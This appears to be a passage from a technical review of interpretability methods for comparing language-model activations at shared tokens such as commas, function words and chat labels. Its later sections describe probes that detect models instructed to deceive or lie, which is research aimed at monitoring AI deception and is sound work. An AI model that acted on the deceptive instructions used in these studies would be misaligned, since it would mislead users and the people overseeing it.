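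With labels, however, simple averages over all tokens did as well as the token-controlled search. Presumably the six symbols appeared in similar enough proportions across the chains that the composition effect was small. Controlling for the token matters more when conditions differ greatly in vocabulary, or when the researcher doesn't know in advance what to look for.

One of their tests on a full-sized language model in effect compares activations at identical tokens. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 statements by one of three invented personas, always followed by the cue "Another statement about myself:". They then expressed the activation at this cue as a mixture of the three personas' typical activations. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. The cue's wording can't explain this result because it was the same for every persona, and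 a longer prompt alone would hardly favour the correct one, so the information must have come from the statements.

In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the interaction in models trained on real text, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. They chose 78 English words that occur as both noun and verb, such as "walk", and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object. The word is in effect the fixed token, and its grammatical role is the condition. They treated "walk" and "walking" as separate words, because otherwise the embedding layer could distinguish the roles before any context was added. For each word and role, they averaged the activations and split the averages into the four terms of the equation above.

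At layer 0, the interaction made up less than 1% of the variation among these averages, in line with the guarantee. By the last layer, its share had risen to between 5% and 24%, depending on the model and the pair of roles. The next table gives shares of the total variation in individual activations, again at the last layer, for the largest model in each of the two families tested. OPT-BabyLM was trained on a small collection of text suitable for children, and Pythia on a far larger and more varied one.

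| Roles and model | Word | Role | Interaction | Remaining context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun or verb, OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% |
| Noun or verb, Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |
| Subject or object, OPT-BabyLM 1.3B | 25.9% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 71.1% |
| Subject or object, Pythia 1.4B | 24.9% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 69.9% |

Across all six models, the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation, the role for 1% to 3%, their interaction for 2% to 8%, and the rest of the context for 56% to 72%. Comparing each word with itself removes the variation due to the word, even when it is much larger than the effect of interest. The variation due to the rest of the context remains, and only averaging over many occurrences can reduce it.

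For nouns and verbs, the interaction was larger than the role's shared effect in every model. The paper's figures imply that the shared effect makes up about 25% to 41% of the squared length of a typical word's noun–verb difference, so a researcher who measured the difference at "walk" alone would mostly be measuring something particular to that word. For subjects and objects, the shared effect makes up 37% to 52%.

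A simple explanation for this could be that "walk", as a noun, tends to follow different words than other nouns do, and its activation just carries over what came before. Houghton and colleagues tested this with a linear map that predicted each activation from the one at the preceding word, trained on words outside the study. The map's predictions accounted for only 8% to 21% of the interaction in the last layer, and a more flexible, non-linear map did hardly any better. They attribute the rest to processing that depends on the word itself. This may somewhat overstate the word's role, since the model can also attend from the current word to words further back, and the preceding activation may not contain all of their information.

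Networks can develop an interaction between word and role even when the data contain none. Houghton and colleagues built artificial languages in which word and role contributed independently to the next token. Small networks with a non-linear step developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with an expected false-alarm rate of 5%. The interaction was tiny, though, with a median share of about 0.6% in the widest networks.

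Nouns and verbs are probably a hard case for the additive model, because a word's meaning often changes with its role. Honesty or hostility might affect different tokens more uniformly, especially function words, whose meanings change little. Neither study tested this, so a direction found at commas may fit commas better than other tokens.

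## What models store at function words and punctuation marks

Function words and punctuation marks are convenient comparison points because almost every text contains them. A comma has hardly any meaning of its own to interfere with the comparison, but its activation often encodes a good deal of the preceding text, and some models use that information later on. This mostly helps the fixed-token method, because a token unaffected by its context would be useless for comparing contexts. However, comparing activations at commas also picks up whatever the model does only at commas.

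### How much the same word varies

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's activation changes from one sentence to another. The study covered BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older kind of network. For a word with $n$ occurrences in different sentences, and activations $h_1$ to $h_n$ in some layer, its self-similarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

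$$\text{SelfSim} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{j} \sum_{k \neq j} \cos(h_j, h_k)$$

If a word occurs three times and the three pairs have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its self-similarity is their average, 0.7. A value of 1 means context makes no difference to the activation's direction. Ethayarajh used only words that appeared in at least five different contexts, and subtracted the average similarity between randomly chosen words, which is well above zero in these models.

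Self-similarity fell from the lower layers to the upper ones in all three models. In every layer, stop words (very common words such as "the", "of" and "to") had some of the lowest values. These words have few distinct senses, so Ethayarajh concludes that a word's activation varies because of the variety of its contexts, not the number of its meanings.

Low self-similarity shows that the activations at "the" are spread out, but not what the spread encodes. Some of it may come from the word's position and some from the noun the model predicts next. In a comparison between two conditions, most of the spread is noise. If dishonesty shifts these activations slightly and everything else in the text shifts them a lot, the researcher will need many occurrences to see the effect, and "the" is one of the few words common enough to provide them.

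Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, looked at where the variation enters. They trained small six-layer transformers of the same design on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words, and translating. They then measured two things for groups of tokens:

- **Change** is the distance between a group's activations in one layer and in the next. The distance comes from a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the best linear match between two sets of vectors, so a change that one linear map could undo for the whole group doesn't count.
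- **Influence** is how far the activations at other tokens move when the researchers stop those tokens from attending to the one under study in a single layer.

In the next-word and translation models, frequent tokens changed more than rare ones. The gap faded towards the top of the next-word model, where Voita and colleagues suspect that the layers mainly predict the next word and no longer draw much on earlier tokens. The masked-word model did not follow this pattern, apparently because it has to reconstruct each token near the end, which is harder for rare ones. Rare tokens generally had more influence than frequent ones. The results for parts of speech were much the same, with prepositions and conjunctions changing more and having less influence.

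On this evidence, function words mostly receive information and pass on little of it. However, some of the difference in influence between function words and rare tokens may come from how the models were trained. When Voita and colleagues retrained the next-word and translation models with a tenth of the input tokens replaced at random, the extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared.

### Ten tokens and three quarters of the features

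Zhang and colleagues propose that 122 "function tokens", which make up 40% of ordinary text, activate whichever features of the context best predict what comes next. To test this, they ran 10,000 documents (about 5 million tokens) through Gemma 2 9B and used SAEs to split the activations at three layers into features. They then drew a graph linking each token to every feature that was active at that token at least once.

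The next table shows what share of the features the most frequent tokens reach between them:

| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23.2% | 51.3% | 37.2% |
| Full stop and comma | 32.0% | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| The same and "the" | 36.9% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| The same and the line break | 39.7% | 71.3% | 59.9% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 48.5% | 76.5% | 68.3% |

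The other six tokens are "and", "to", "of", "a", "in" and white space. In layer 20, the full stop alone reaches half of the features.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because frequent tokens have more chances to be linked to a feature. The study links a token to a feature if the feature is active at even one occurrence of the token, and it doesn't correct for how often the token occurs. If commas make up 3.6% of the sample, as they do in the study's larger count of web text, the sample contains about 180,000 of them. A feature that is active at one position in 10,000, whatever the token, would be active at about 18 of those commas, so a link is practically certain. A word that occurs 50 times would have a 0.5% chance of a link with the same feature. Frequent tokens would therefore be linked to far more features than rare ones even if their activations contained no more context.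 A fairer test would use the same number of occurrences of every token.

Frequency can't easily explain the differences in coverage between layers, though, because the ten tokens are equally frequent in all of them. Their coverage rises from 48.5% in layer 9 to 76.5% in layer 20. The SAEs for the two layers may differ in how many features are active at once, which would also affect coverage. Still, the rise is consistent with these tokens gathering information from a wide range of context by the middle of the model.

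The uncorrected figure suggests that most features can appear at a full stop or comma, which is useful to someone choosing a fixed token. But a feature may be linked to a token by a single occurrence among many thousands, so the feature of interest may be too rare there to measure.

Zhang and colleagues also followed a few features through individual prompts. One prompt began "Answer the question in Chinese: What is the capital of Russia?" and another asked the same about the UK. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a feature for speaking Chinese became active at "Chinese", and one for Russia at "Russia". Both became active again at later function tokens. In the UK prompt, a different combination of features was active at the same function tokens. This is a small example of a fixed-token comparison, since the active features at the same line break differ between the prompts because of one earlier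 word. The content tokens in these examples showed little sign of reactivating earlier features, but a handful of prompts can't establish a general rule.

To find the feature for speaking Chinese, the researchers took the activation at the final line break of a prompt that demanded an answer in Chinese and added it at the final line break of 20 prompts that didn't. They tried this in each layer and picked the one where the model most often switched to Chinese. They then used an SAE to split the added vector into features and searched the strongest ones for the feature that caused the switch.

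Adding that feature at the final line break was enough to change the answer. The model answered "Where is Mount Fuji?" with "Japan" in Chinese characters. With the feature for Russia, it answered "Russia". It also named Moscow State University when asked for a university, so the feature did more than make the model write "Russia".

The activation at that line break can clearly steer the answer, but it is unclear whether this is because the line break is a function token. It is also the last token before the answer, so the model predicts the answer's first word from it. A content word in that position might have steered the answer just as much, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

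The training data may explain why function tokens take up so much context. Zhang and colleagues trained two models from scratch and tracked the loss, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the token that actually follows. In the larger model, with 8 billion parameters, the losses were:

| Current token | Next token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Content | 4.27 |
| Content | Content | 3.08 |
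| Function | Function | 1.87 |
| Content | Function | 1.64 |

The hardest tokens to predict are content tokens that follow function tokens. After "the", almost any noun is possible, and only the wider context can narrow the choice. A model that collects context at "the" will therefore predict better, and training favors that behavior. This explanation seems plausible, but the gap between the first two rows probably overstates the effect, because many content tokens are later parts of a split word, which are easy to predict from the part before.

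If the explanation is right, a difference in activations at "the" between friendly and hostile texts may partly reflect the different nouns that tend to follow it, so vocabulary can still affect the comparison.

### Recovering the earlier text

*LLM-Microscope* used a more direct method than counting features. It ranked tokens by how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from their activations. The method combines one token's activations from all layers into a single vector and passes this through a small network. A trainable copy of the model then uses the result to predict the preceding text. A lower loss on the true text implies that the activations contained more context. Determiners and punctuation ranked highest in models of different sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

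Because the method pools all layers, it doesn't show at which layers the context is easiest to recover. Frequency may also affect the results. During training, the copy sees far more examples of "the" than of any one noun, so it may simply become better at reading "the".

The same study deleted these tokens from the input of four models and measured how much accuracy the models lost on two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. BABILong-4k hides a few relevant facts in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text.

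| What the researchers deleted | Loss on MMLU (percentage points) | Loss on BABILong-4k (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 0.7–1.4 | 2.9–5.1 |
| Articles | 0.6–1.5 | −0.1–3.4 |
| Stop words | 3.0–6.5 | 4.0–8.6 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged dispensable | 1.6–3.1 | 2.8–6.1 |

Nearly every deletion hurt performance, and punctuation mattered more in the long texts. *LLM-Microscope* takes this as a sign that models store context in these tokens, but the deletions don't show that, because they also remove grammar and sometimes meaning. "The keys are on the table" and "The keys are under the table" differ only in a preposition. Even when GPT-4o selected deletions meant to preserve the meaning, the models were left with clipped text of a kind they had rarely seen in training. A better test is to change only the activations and leave the text intact.

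### Changing the activations at punctuation marks

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, started with film reviews built on a template, such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They found a single direction in the activations at the adjective that separates positive from negative reviews. Three different methods gave nearly the same direction.

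They then removed the sentiment direction from the model's activations on real one-sentence reviews. Removing it at every token lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 18 points compared with 38 for all tokens.

A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the sentiment information stored at one must have come from earlier words, and the model evidently used it to produce its output. Tigges and colleagues call this the "summarization motif". The model first collects sentiment information at places such as commas, full stops and certain nouns, and then uses what is stored there. They found it in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma and Qwen.

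The 18 points are only a rough measure of how much sentiment information the commas hold. Other tokens may hold some of the same information, which would reduce the damage. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single direction may not fully capture sentiment. If so, removing the sentiment direction could leave some of that information at the commas.

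In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models depend on punctuation in logic puzzles. They got very different results for GPT-2 Small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They first trained all three to answer puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. The models reached 93% to 96% accuracy.

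The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, each on one layer at a time. In the first, they set the activations at all full stops and question marks to zero, and punctuation counted as necessary in that layer if accuracy collapsed. In the second, they set the activations at all other tokens to zero, and punctuation counted as sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

| Model | Layers where punctuation is both necessary and sufficient |
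|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma | none |

In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of them, so the same information must also have been available at other tokens. The three models differ in size, design, original training and fine-tuning, so it's hard to tell why their results differ.

In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark was necessary and sufficient on its own. But the question comes at the end of the puzzle, and the model probably gives its answer from the last token, so the information has to be there by the late layers, whatever that token is. The final line break in Gemma 2 raises the same problem of interpretation.

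Setting activations to zero is also a crude intervention, because it creates states that never occur in normal use. For example, in layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when the question mark was the only token left, but low when only the full stops were missing, even though more of the text remained. The researchers suspect that the remaining tokens "dilute" the question mark, and accuracy dropped gradually as they restored more of them.

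Their swapping experiment avoids that problem because it replaces one real activation with another. For example, one puzzle begins "Dave is nice." and another begins "Ben is purple." The researchers replaced the activation at the first full stop of the first puzzle with the one from the second, then asked, "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers as if it had read the second puzzle, the activation at the full stop must have carried that fact.

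In DeepSeek, swapping the full stop worked in a little over 20% of cases in the earliest layers, about 60% at layer 4, and about 20% after that. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was weak in every layer of Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that this difference is related to the length of text each model can handle, or to Gemma having been trained to imitate a larger model. Swapping the words of the sentence instead had a strong effect at first, which then fell sharply. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this fall coincided with the peak for the full stop. These two models seem to move the content of a sentence onto its full stop within the first few layers.

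This result and the finding that frequent tokens have little influence measure different things. A comma may matter little for most of the words after it but a great deal for one judgement about the whole text. The models from 2019 were also small and worked on single sentences, where there is less to summarise.

Because models differ in where they store information, a researcher who uses the fixed-token method and finds no sign of a property at full stops in Gemma can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it. The model may store that information at other tokens.

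### Attention sinks and very large activations

Some function words and punctuation marks have unusual activations for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. The weights an attention head gives to the available positions normally must add up to one. Even when no position is relevant to a head, the weight must go somewhere, and many heads put it on the same few positions. These positions are called attention sinks because they draw much attention from later positions regardless of their meaning. The first token is usually the sink.

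Chauhan and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on attention sinks. Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerge naturally during training. Barbero and colleagues argue that models may need them in long texts to keep the activations at different tokens from becoming too similar.

Models also produce massive activations, which are values far larger than the others. Sun and colleagues (2024) report that these often occur at the first tokens of a text, at full stops and at line breaks. Zhang and colleagues cite this finding as support for their theory that function tokens govern prediction. It could equally mean that some of these tokens serve as attention sinks, which would have more to do with how attention works than with what the text says.

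A few tokens with massive activations can distort an average. Suppose one number in the activation is about 1 at an ordinary full stop and 1,000 at a full stop with a massive activation. If 2% of the full stops in condition A have a massive activation, the average there is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 20.98. If only 1% do in condition B, the average is 10.99. The difference of about 10 is ten times the ordinary value, but it doesn't reflect any difference in honesty or hostility. This could easily happen if the texts in A are shorter, because the first full stop of a text then makes up a larger share of all full stops. It is therefore better to leave out the first tokens and any other sinks when collecting activations.

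Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, came across the first-token problem while looking for SAE features in Llama 3 8B that correspond to parts of speech. In short test sentences such as "I saw the cute cat", some features that were active at "I" seemed unrelated to pronouns. To check, the researchers put "1." in front of each sentence. At least several of the features that had been active at "I" were then active at "1" instead. They print one example but report that every case they tried behaved the same way.

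The change altered neither "I" nor any other word in the sentence, so these features evidently respond to being first in the text. Matching tokens is therefore not enough to make two activations comparable. If "The" opens every text in one condition and usually comes later in the other, the comparison will pick up features for the first position, which a researcher could easily mistake for features of the condition.

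### Whether the results carry over to content words

The evidence so far shows that a model's activations at function words and punctuation marks can hold a lot of context. But researchers usually want to know about the whole text, and most of its meaning is in the content words. A difference in activations at "the" would therefore be more useful if it also appeared at content words such as "house" and "argue".

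Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, compared how the two kinds of words develop from layer to layer. They left out punctuation and studied two models that read in both directions, ModernBERT and BigBird, and two that read from left to right, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. For each part of speech, they estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the activations vary. The estimate relies on counting neighbours. In a space with $d$ dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by a factor $\tau$ shrinks its volume by $\tau^d$, and the number of points in it should fall accordingly:

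$$d = \frac{\log(k_{\text{small}} / k_{\text{large}})}{\log \tau}$$

Here $k_{\text{large}}$ and $k_{\text{small}}$ are the average numbers of neighbours in the larger and smaller ball. If halving the radius reduces the average from 80 neighbours to 10, a factor of $2^3$, then $d$ is 3.

Function words tended to reach their highest dimension, and then contract, in earlier layers than content words. In Gemma 2 2B, determiners, pronouns and prepositions peaked at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while nouns and adjectives peaked later. Verbs and adverbs in that model, however, followed the same pattern as the function words. Vallisa and colleagues trained a classifier only on how the geometry around a token changed across the layers. With data from all four models, it distinguished function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% when the researchers shuffled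 each token's data. With data from a single model, accuracy was about 80%.

Function and content words may therefore be at different stages of processing in any one layer. If a researcher finds a difference at "the" in layer 10 but not at nouns, the difference may appear at nouns in layer 15. The parts of speech became more alike in the last layers of all four models, so comparing function and content words in only one layer could be misleading.

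Bondielli and colleagues counted how many SAE features they needed to cover 95% of the words in each category. In the layer they studied most closely, they needed 16 for prepositions, 34 for nouns and 60 for proper names. But they warn against reading too much into this, because a category with only a few unchanging words needs only a few features to cover them. Much of the contrast between function words and content words may therefore come from which words each category contains, and comparing "the" with "the" removes that difference.

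Another experiment by Vallisa and colleagues shows how much information function words can pick up from the surrounding text. They took 928 abstracts of medical papers from 15 specialties, such as oncology and neurology. For each abstract, they averaged the activations over the content words and, separately, over the determiners, pronouns and prepositions. A classifier then predicted the specialty from one of these averages. In the early layers, it was far more accurate with content words, as expected when some texts mention tumours and others seizures. Around layer 19, its accuracy with function words rose steeply and ended up almost as high as with content words.

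By that point, the average activation over words like "the" and "of" is enough to distinguish cancer research from neurology, so a difference in subject between honest and dishonest texts could also show up at their function words. The researchers used only the two models that read in both directions, where the activation at "the" can reflect the noun that follows it. The effect could well be weaker in a left-to-right model.

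Work on sentiment provides the best evidence that context affects activations at content words and punctuation marks along a shared direction. Tigges and colleagues learned a sentiment direction at adjectives and found that it also mattered at commas. Context also shifts content words along this direction. In "You never fail", GPT-2 Small at first represents "fail" as negative, then as positive in later layers. The sign flipped in at least 96% of 27 such examples. A researcher who wanted to rely on commas would need to test the reverse, by learning a direction at commas and trying it on adjectives.

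Ethayarajh's measurements are less encouraging for the idea that context shifts every word in a sentence in the same way. If it did, words from the same sentence should resemble each other more than words from different ones. In BERT they did, though less so in the upper layers. In GPT-2, after correction for the general similarity of all activations, words in the same sentence were no more alike than words picked at random. A small common shift could still exist, since the differences between words like "the" and "house" are large enough to hide it, and averaging over thousands of texts might reveal it. But in a model like GPT-2, most of the effect of context on a word appears to be specific to that word.

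## Choosing the tokens and the texts to compare

Comparing activations at commas may give a different answer from comparing them at "the", because context affects different tokens differently. The choice of texts matters just as much, because it determines what else differs between the conditions besides the property under study. Neither choice has a standard protocol, but work on authorship, tokenizers, attention sinks and probes suggests some rules.

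### Function words in authorship studies

Statisticians used function words to compare texts on different subjects long before language models existed. The best-known case is the Federalist Papers, 85 essays supporting the US Constitution, published in 1787 and 1788 under the name "Publius". Historians long disagreed about who wrote 12 of them. As Jeong and Rockova (2025) recount in *From Small to Large Language Models*, average sentence length did not distinguish the two main candidates, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison. In 1963, Mosteller and Wallace compared how often each man used articles, prepositions and conjunctions, and concluded that Madison had written all 12.

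*Function Words in Authorship Attribution* (Kestemont, 2014) explains why function words are useful for identifying authors. Earlier scholars had relied on striking, rare words, which often depend on the topic and are the first thing an imitator copies. Function words are frequent, every author writing in the same language and period has to use them, and their frequency depends much less on the topic.

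Only part of this argument carries over to activations. Authorship studies count function words, while the fixed-token method uses the model's activations at each occurrence instead of the counts. Common tokens are still useful, but even if they are equally frequent in every subject, the activations at them can reveal a text's subject, as they did in the experiment with medical abstracts.

Function words also carry style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced every content word with a placeholder and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on the books of a single author. For five of the eight authors, the model still predicted its own author's writing reliably better than the others'. When the researchers replaced the function words instead, the same was true for six. If one person wrote the honest texts in an experiment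 and another wrote the dishonest ones, a difference at commas may reflect the writers. Having the same person or model write both is safer.

*POSNoise* (Halvani and Graner, 2020) offers a good starting list of candidate tokens. To stop authorship software from relying on topic, it keeps conjunctions, determiners, prepositions, pronouns, quantifiers and punctuation, and masks most other words. Pronouns are the doubtful group. Kestemont notes that they vary with genre and narrative perspective, and that many authorship studies delete them. They are also doubtful as fixed comparison points for activations, because "she" refers to someone, and its activation probably encodes something about that person.

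The list also depends on the language. English uses "with a sword" where Latin uses the single word "ensi", whose ending carries the grammar. Function words are rarer in such languages, so punctuation may be the better choice.

### Rules for choosing tokens

The first step is to identify the token by its number in the vocabulary, not by its spelling. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (Land and Meister, 2026) shows that in most vocabularies a word can have up to six entries: lower case, capitalised or all capitals, each with or without a space in front. Land and Meister found that OpenAI's cl100k tokenizer stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in 4.2 forms on average, and 771 of them in all six. The two occurrences of "to" in "to be or not to be" are different tokens, because only the second follows a space. Each entry has its own row in the embedding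 table, so a search by spelling would mix different starting vectors, and the difference at layer 0 might not be zero.

*TokEval* (2026) explains that punctuation marks can merge with their neighbours if the tokenizer's initial split leaves them in the same chunk. One scheme in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) prevents this by putting every punctuation mark in its own chunk. Where a tokenizer keeps runs of punctuation together, a full stop and the closing quotation mark after it can become one token. A search for the plain full stop would then miss the ends of most quotations. If only the hostile texts contain dialogue, the plain full stops in them will come disproportionately from the narration. The merged mark can serve as another fixed token if both conditions contain enough of it.

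The next step is to count how often each candidate occurs in each condition. A set of 500 texts of 200 tokens each has 100,000 tokens, and about 3,600 of them will be commas. A word that makes up one token in 2,000 will occur only about 50 times. The smaller of the two counts matters most, since 3,000 occurrences in one condition can't make up for 12 in the other. There is no agreed minimum. The toolkit by Marques and colleagues reports the counts but leaves the user to decide whether they are enough.

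Ten commas from one text provide less information than ten commas from ten texts, because commas from the same text share a writer, a topic and much of their context. Marques and colleagues keep only the first occurrence in each document, so that a long document can't dominate the sample. This is a poor choice for commas, since the first comma has the least text before it. Picking one random later comma from each text provides more context and still weights the texts equally.

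It is best to use several tokens with different grammatical roles. A difference that appears only at "the" and "a" might come from the nouns the model predicts will follow, since both words usually introduce a noun. That explanation is less likely if the difference also appears at the comma, "of" and "and".

Some tokens have more than one use. A comma can separate list items or clauses, and "to" can be a preposition or part of an infinitive. Suppose a feature's average activation is 2 at list commas and 1 at clause commas in both conditions. If 60% of the commas in condition A are list commas but only 20% in condition B, the feature's average over all commas is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 in A and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 in B. The difference of 0.4 is a composition effect caused by the different mix of comma uses, and matching tokens by vocabulary number doesn't remove it.

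Models seem to distinguish between uses of the same token. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several SAE features for the full stop. One is for the end of a sentence, particularly before a continuation such as "This is because" or "In addition", while another is also active at the digit after a decimal point. A researcher can use a grammatical parser to sort the occurrences by use, then compare list commas with other list commas. The separation will be imperfect in a left-to-right model, because the words before a comma don't always reveal which kind it is.

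The last step is to leave out tokens with massive activations, most of which occur early in a text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that their location depends on the model:

| Location | Models |
|---|---|
| First token only | GPT-2, MPT, Llama 2 13B |
| First token and the first full stop or line break | Llama 2 7B |
| First token, various delimiters and some words such as "and" and "of" | Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Falcon 40B, Phi-2 |

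In the third group, the affected tokens include those a researcher would want to use as comparison points. In Mixtral, they mostly occur early in a 4,096-token text. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B is about 2,000, roughly 10,000 times the median.

These tokens also carry little usable context. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), the activations at different affected tokens in Llama 2 7B pointed in nearly the same direction once the massive values had appeared. The model rescales each activation before every attention and feed-forward block. Because a few huge values dominate the activation, rescaling shrinks the rest to almost nothing, and the next block receives very little information about the comma's context.

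A simple remedy is to skip the first 50 tokens or so and drop any remaining activation that contains a massive value. Sun, Chen and colleagues define a massive value as one above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. Some models may not need this. Massive values practically disappeared when Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with gated attention, which scales the output of attention according to the current activation.

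Many models are designed to receive a special token that marks the beginning of the text, and the researcher must include it in both conditions or leave it out of both. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B has its massive activation at the first full stop when this token is absent. When the token is present, the massive activation occurs at the token instead, and the full stop has ordinary activations. Including the token in only one condition could therefore produce a difference that looks like a large effect of context.

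### Three ways to choose the texts

Researchers can take common tokens from natural text, end every prompt with the same words, or put an identical passage after different openings. These designs differ in how much they hold fixed:

| Design | Same in both conditions | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Common tokens in natural text | The token | Position, topic, style and all surrounding words |
| Fixed ending after varying prompts | The token and the words next to it | The rest of the prompt, including its length |
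| Identical passage after different openings | Every token in the passage and their order | The opening |

Natural text is what the model reads in use, and it provides large samples. The comparison of commas in friendly and hostile conversations uses natural text, as does the comparison of "of", "so" and "that" in different reasoning operations. However, texts that differ in hostility can also differ in length, topic and style. The researcher can match the texts for these, but not for confounds she hasn't thought of.

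#### A fixed ending

A fixed ending is easy to arrange with chat models because they read a conversation as one text in which labels mark the speakers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used the colon after the label "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. This is the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Hollowell repeated with Gemma. The emotion vectors may partly reflect the vocabulary of the stories, but here the researchers measured them at the same token in every prompt.

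One experiment used 12 messages that suggest an emotion without naming it. Good news raised the "happy" and "proud" vectors at the colon, and loss or danger raised the "sad" and "afraid" vectors. The "loving" vector rose in all 12, perhaps because Claude tends to answer with sympathy. However, the messages differed in almost every word, so the activations at the colon might only have reflected cheerful or gloomy words earlier in the text.

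To rule this out, they wrote messages that differed only in a number. One set began "I just took" and gave a dose of Tylenol (a painkiller) for back pain, with doses ranging from safe to dangerous. The emotion vectors at the colon changed with the dose. A number has no emotional tone of its own, so the model must have combined it with the rest of the sentence.

The choice of fixed token also determines what the comparison measures. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings differ from the expected tone of the reply. In one, a user has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency on a coworker's advice. The researchers measured the emotion vectors at the full stop near the end of the user's message and at the colon before the reply, then averaged them over 20 tokens of the model's reply. The values at the colon correlated with those in the reply at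 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the full stop. The correlation between the full stop and the colon was only 0.11.

The full stop seems to reflect mainly the user's mood, while the colon, only a few words away, seems to reflect mainly the planned reply. Eight messages are too few for precise figures, and the colon is bound to carry some information about the reply because the model predicts the reply's first word there. A researcher who wants to know how a model interprets a message should probably not measure at the colon.

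*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares activations under neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions at the last token before the model answers "True" or "False". A deceptive instruction should reverse the answer for a given statement, so the activation at that token must differ simply because the model is about to write a different word, whether or not it also represents deception.

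Researchers can also add the ending themselves, as Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) did with Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*. They turned true and false statements into short conversations that end with the assistant telling the truth or a falsehood, and trained probes on the activation at the last token. The probes did well on other short conversations but poorly on longer ones, where unrelated small talk followed the statement and the last token was part of that small talk.

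They then ended every conversation with the same phrase, asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained a lie. Probes trained on short conversations became much better at classifying long ones. A control phrase, a request for the number of letters in the conversation, also helped, but less. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from standardising the ending, and the rest from asking about lies.

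A phrase that asks about lies may prompt the model to work out an answer it would not otherwise have produced. The probe would then measure that answer rather than anything the model had represented during the conversation. This is less likely with a neutral phrase, though the signal may be weaker. The phrase about lies also slightly reduced accuracy between different kinds of short conversation, where the statement was already at the end.

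#### An identical passage

The tightest control comes from putting the same passage after different openings. In another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user says they have been married for ten years and things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. The rest of the message is the same in both versions. The user says the couple are throwing a big anniversary party tomorrow, with close friends and live music, and asks what to do.

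At "hard" and "good", the vector for "happy" differed most in the early layers, which mainly reflect the word itself. In the shared passage, it differed in the late layers but hardly at all in the early ones. The difference was largest at "throwing", stayed low through the rest of the passage, and then became very pronounced at the colon. The passage's wording can't explain this, and neither can its position if "hard" and "good" are one token each. A researcher who measured only at "music" might have concluded that the context hardly mattered.

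A second Tylenol message works the same way. The user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, says all the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ only in the first digit of the dose. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference. In later layers, activation of the "terrified" vector was higher for the larger dose, especially at the colon. The user's stated mood is cheerful in both versions, so the vectors don't simply follow it.

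If both conditions use the same passage, the comparison can include every token, not just function words. Each token occurs equally often in both conditions, so the composition effect is zero even in an average over the whole passage. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use this to train probes for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and then insert the same factual statement as its reply. The probe learns to use the activations averaged over the reply to identify which instruction the model received.

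The probe is not given the activations from the last five tokens of each reply. In a sentence about the blue whale, it is given the activations up to "The blue whale is the" but not those at "largest". This keeps the probe from learning whether the statement is true. A completed true statement would fit the honest instruction and clash with the deceptive one, and the probe might detect that clash.

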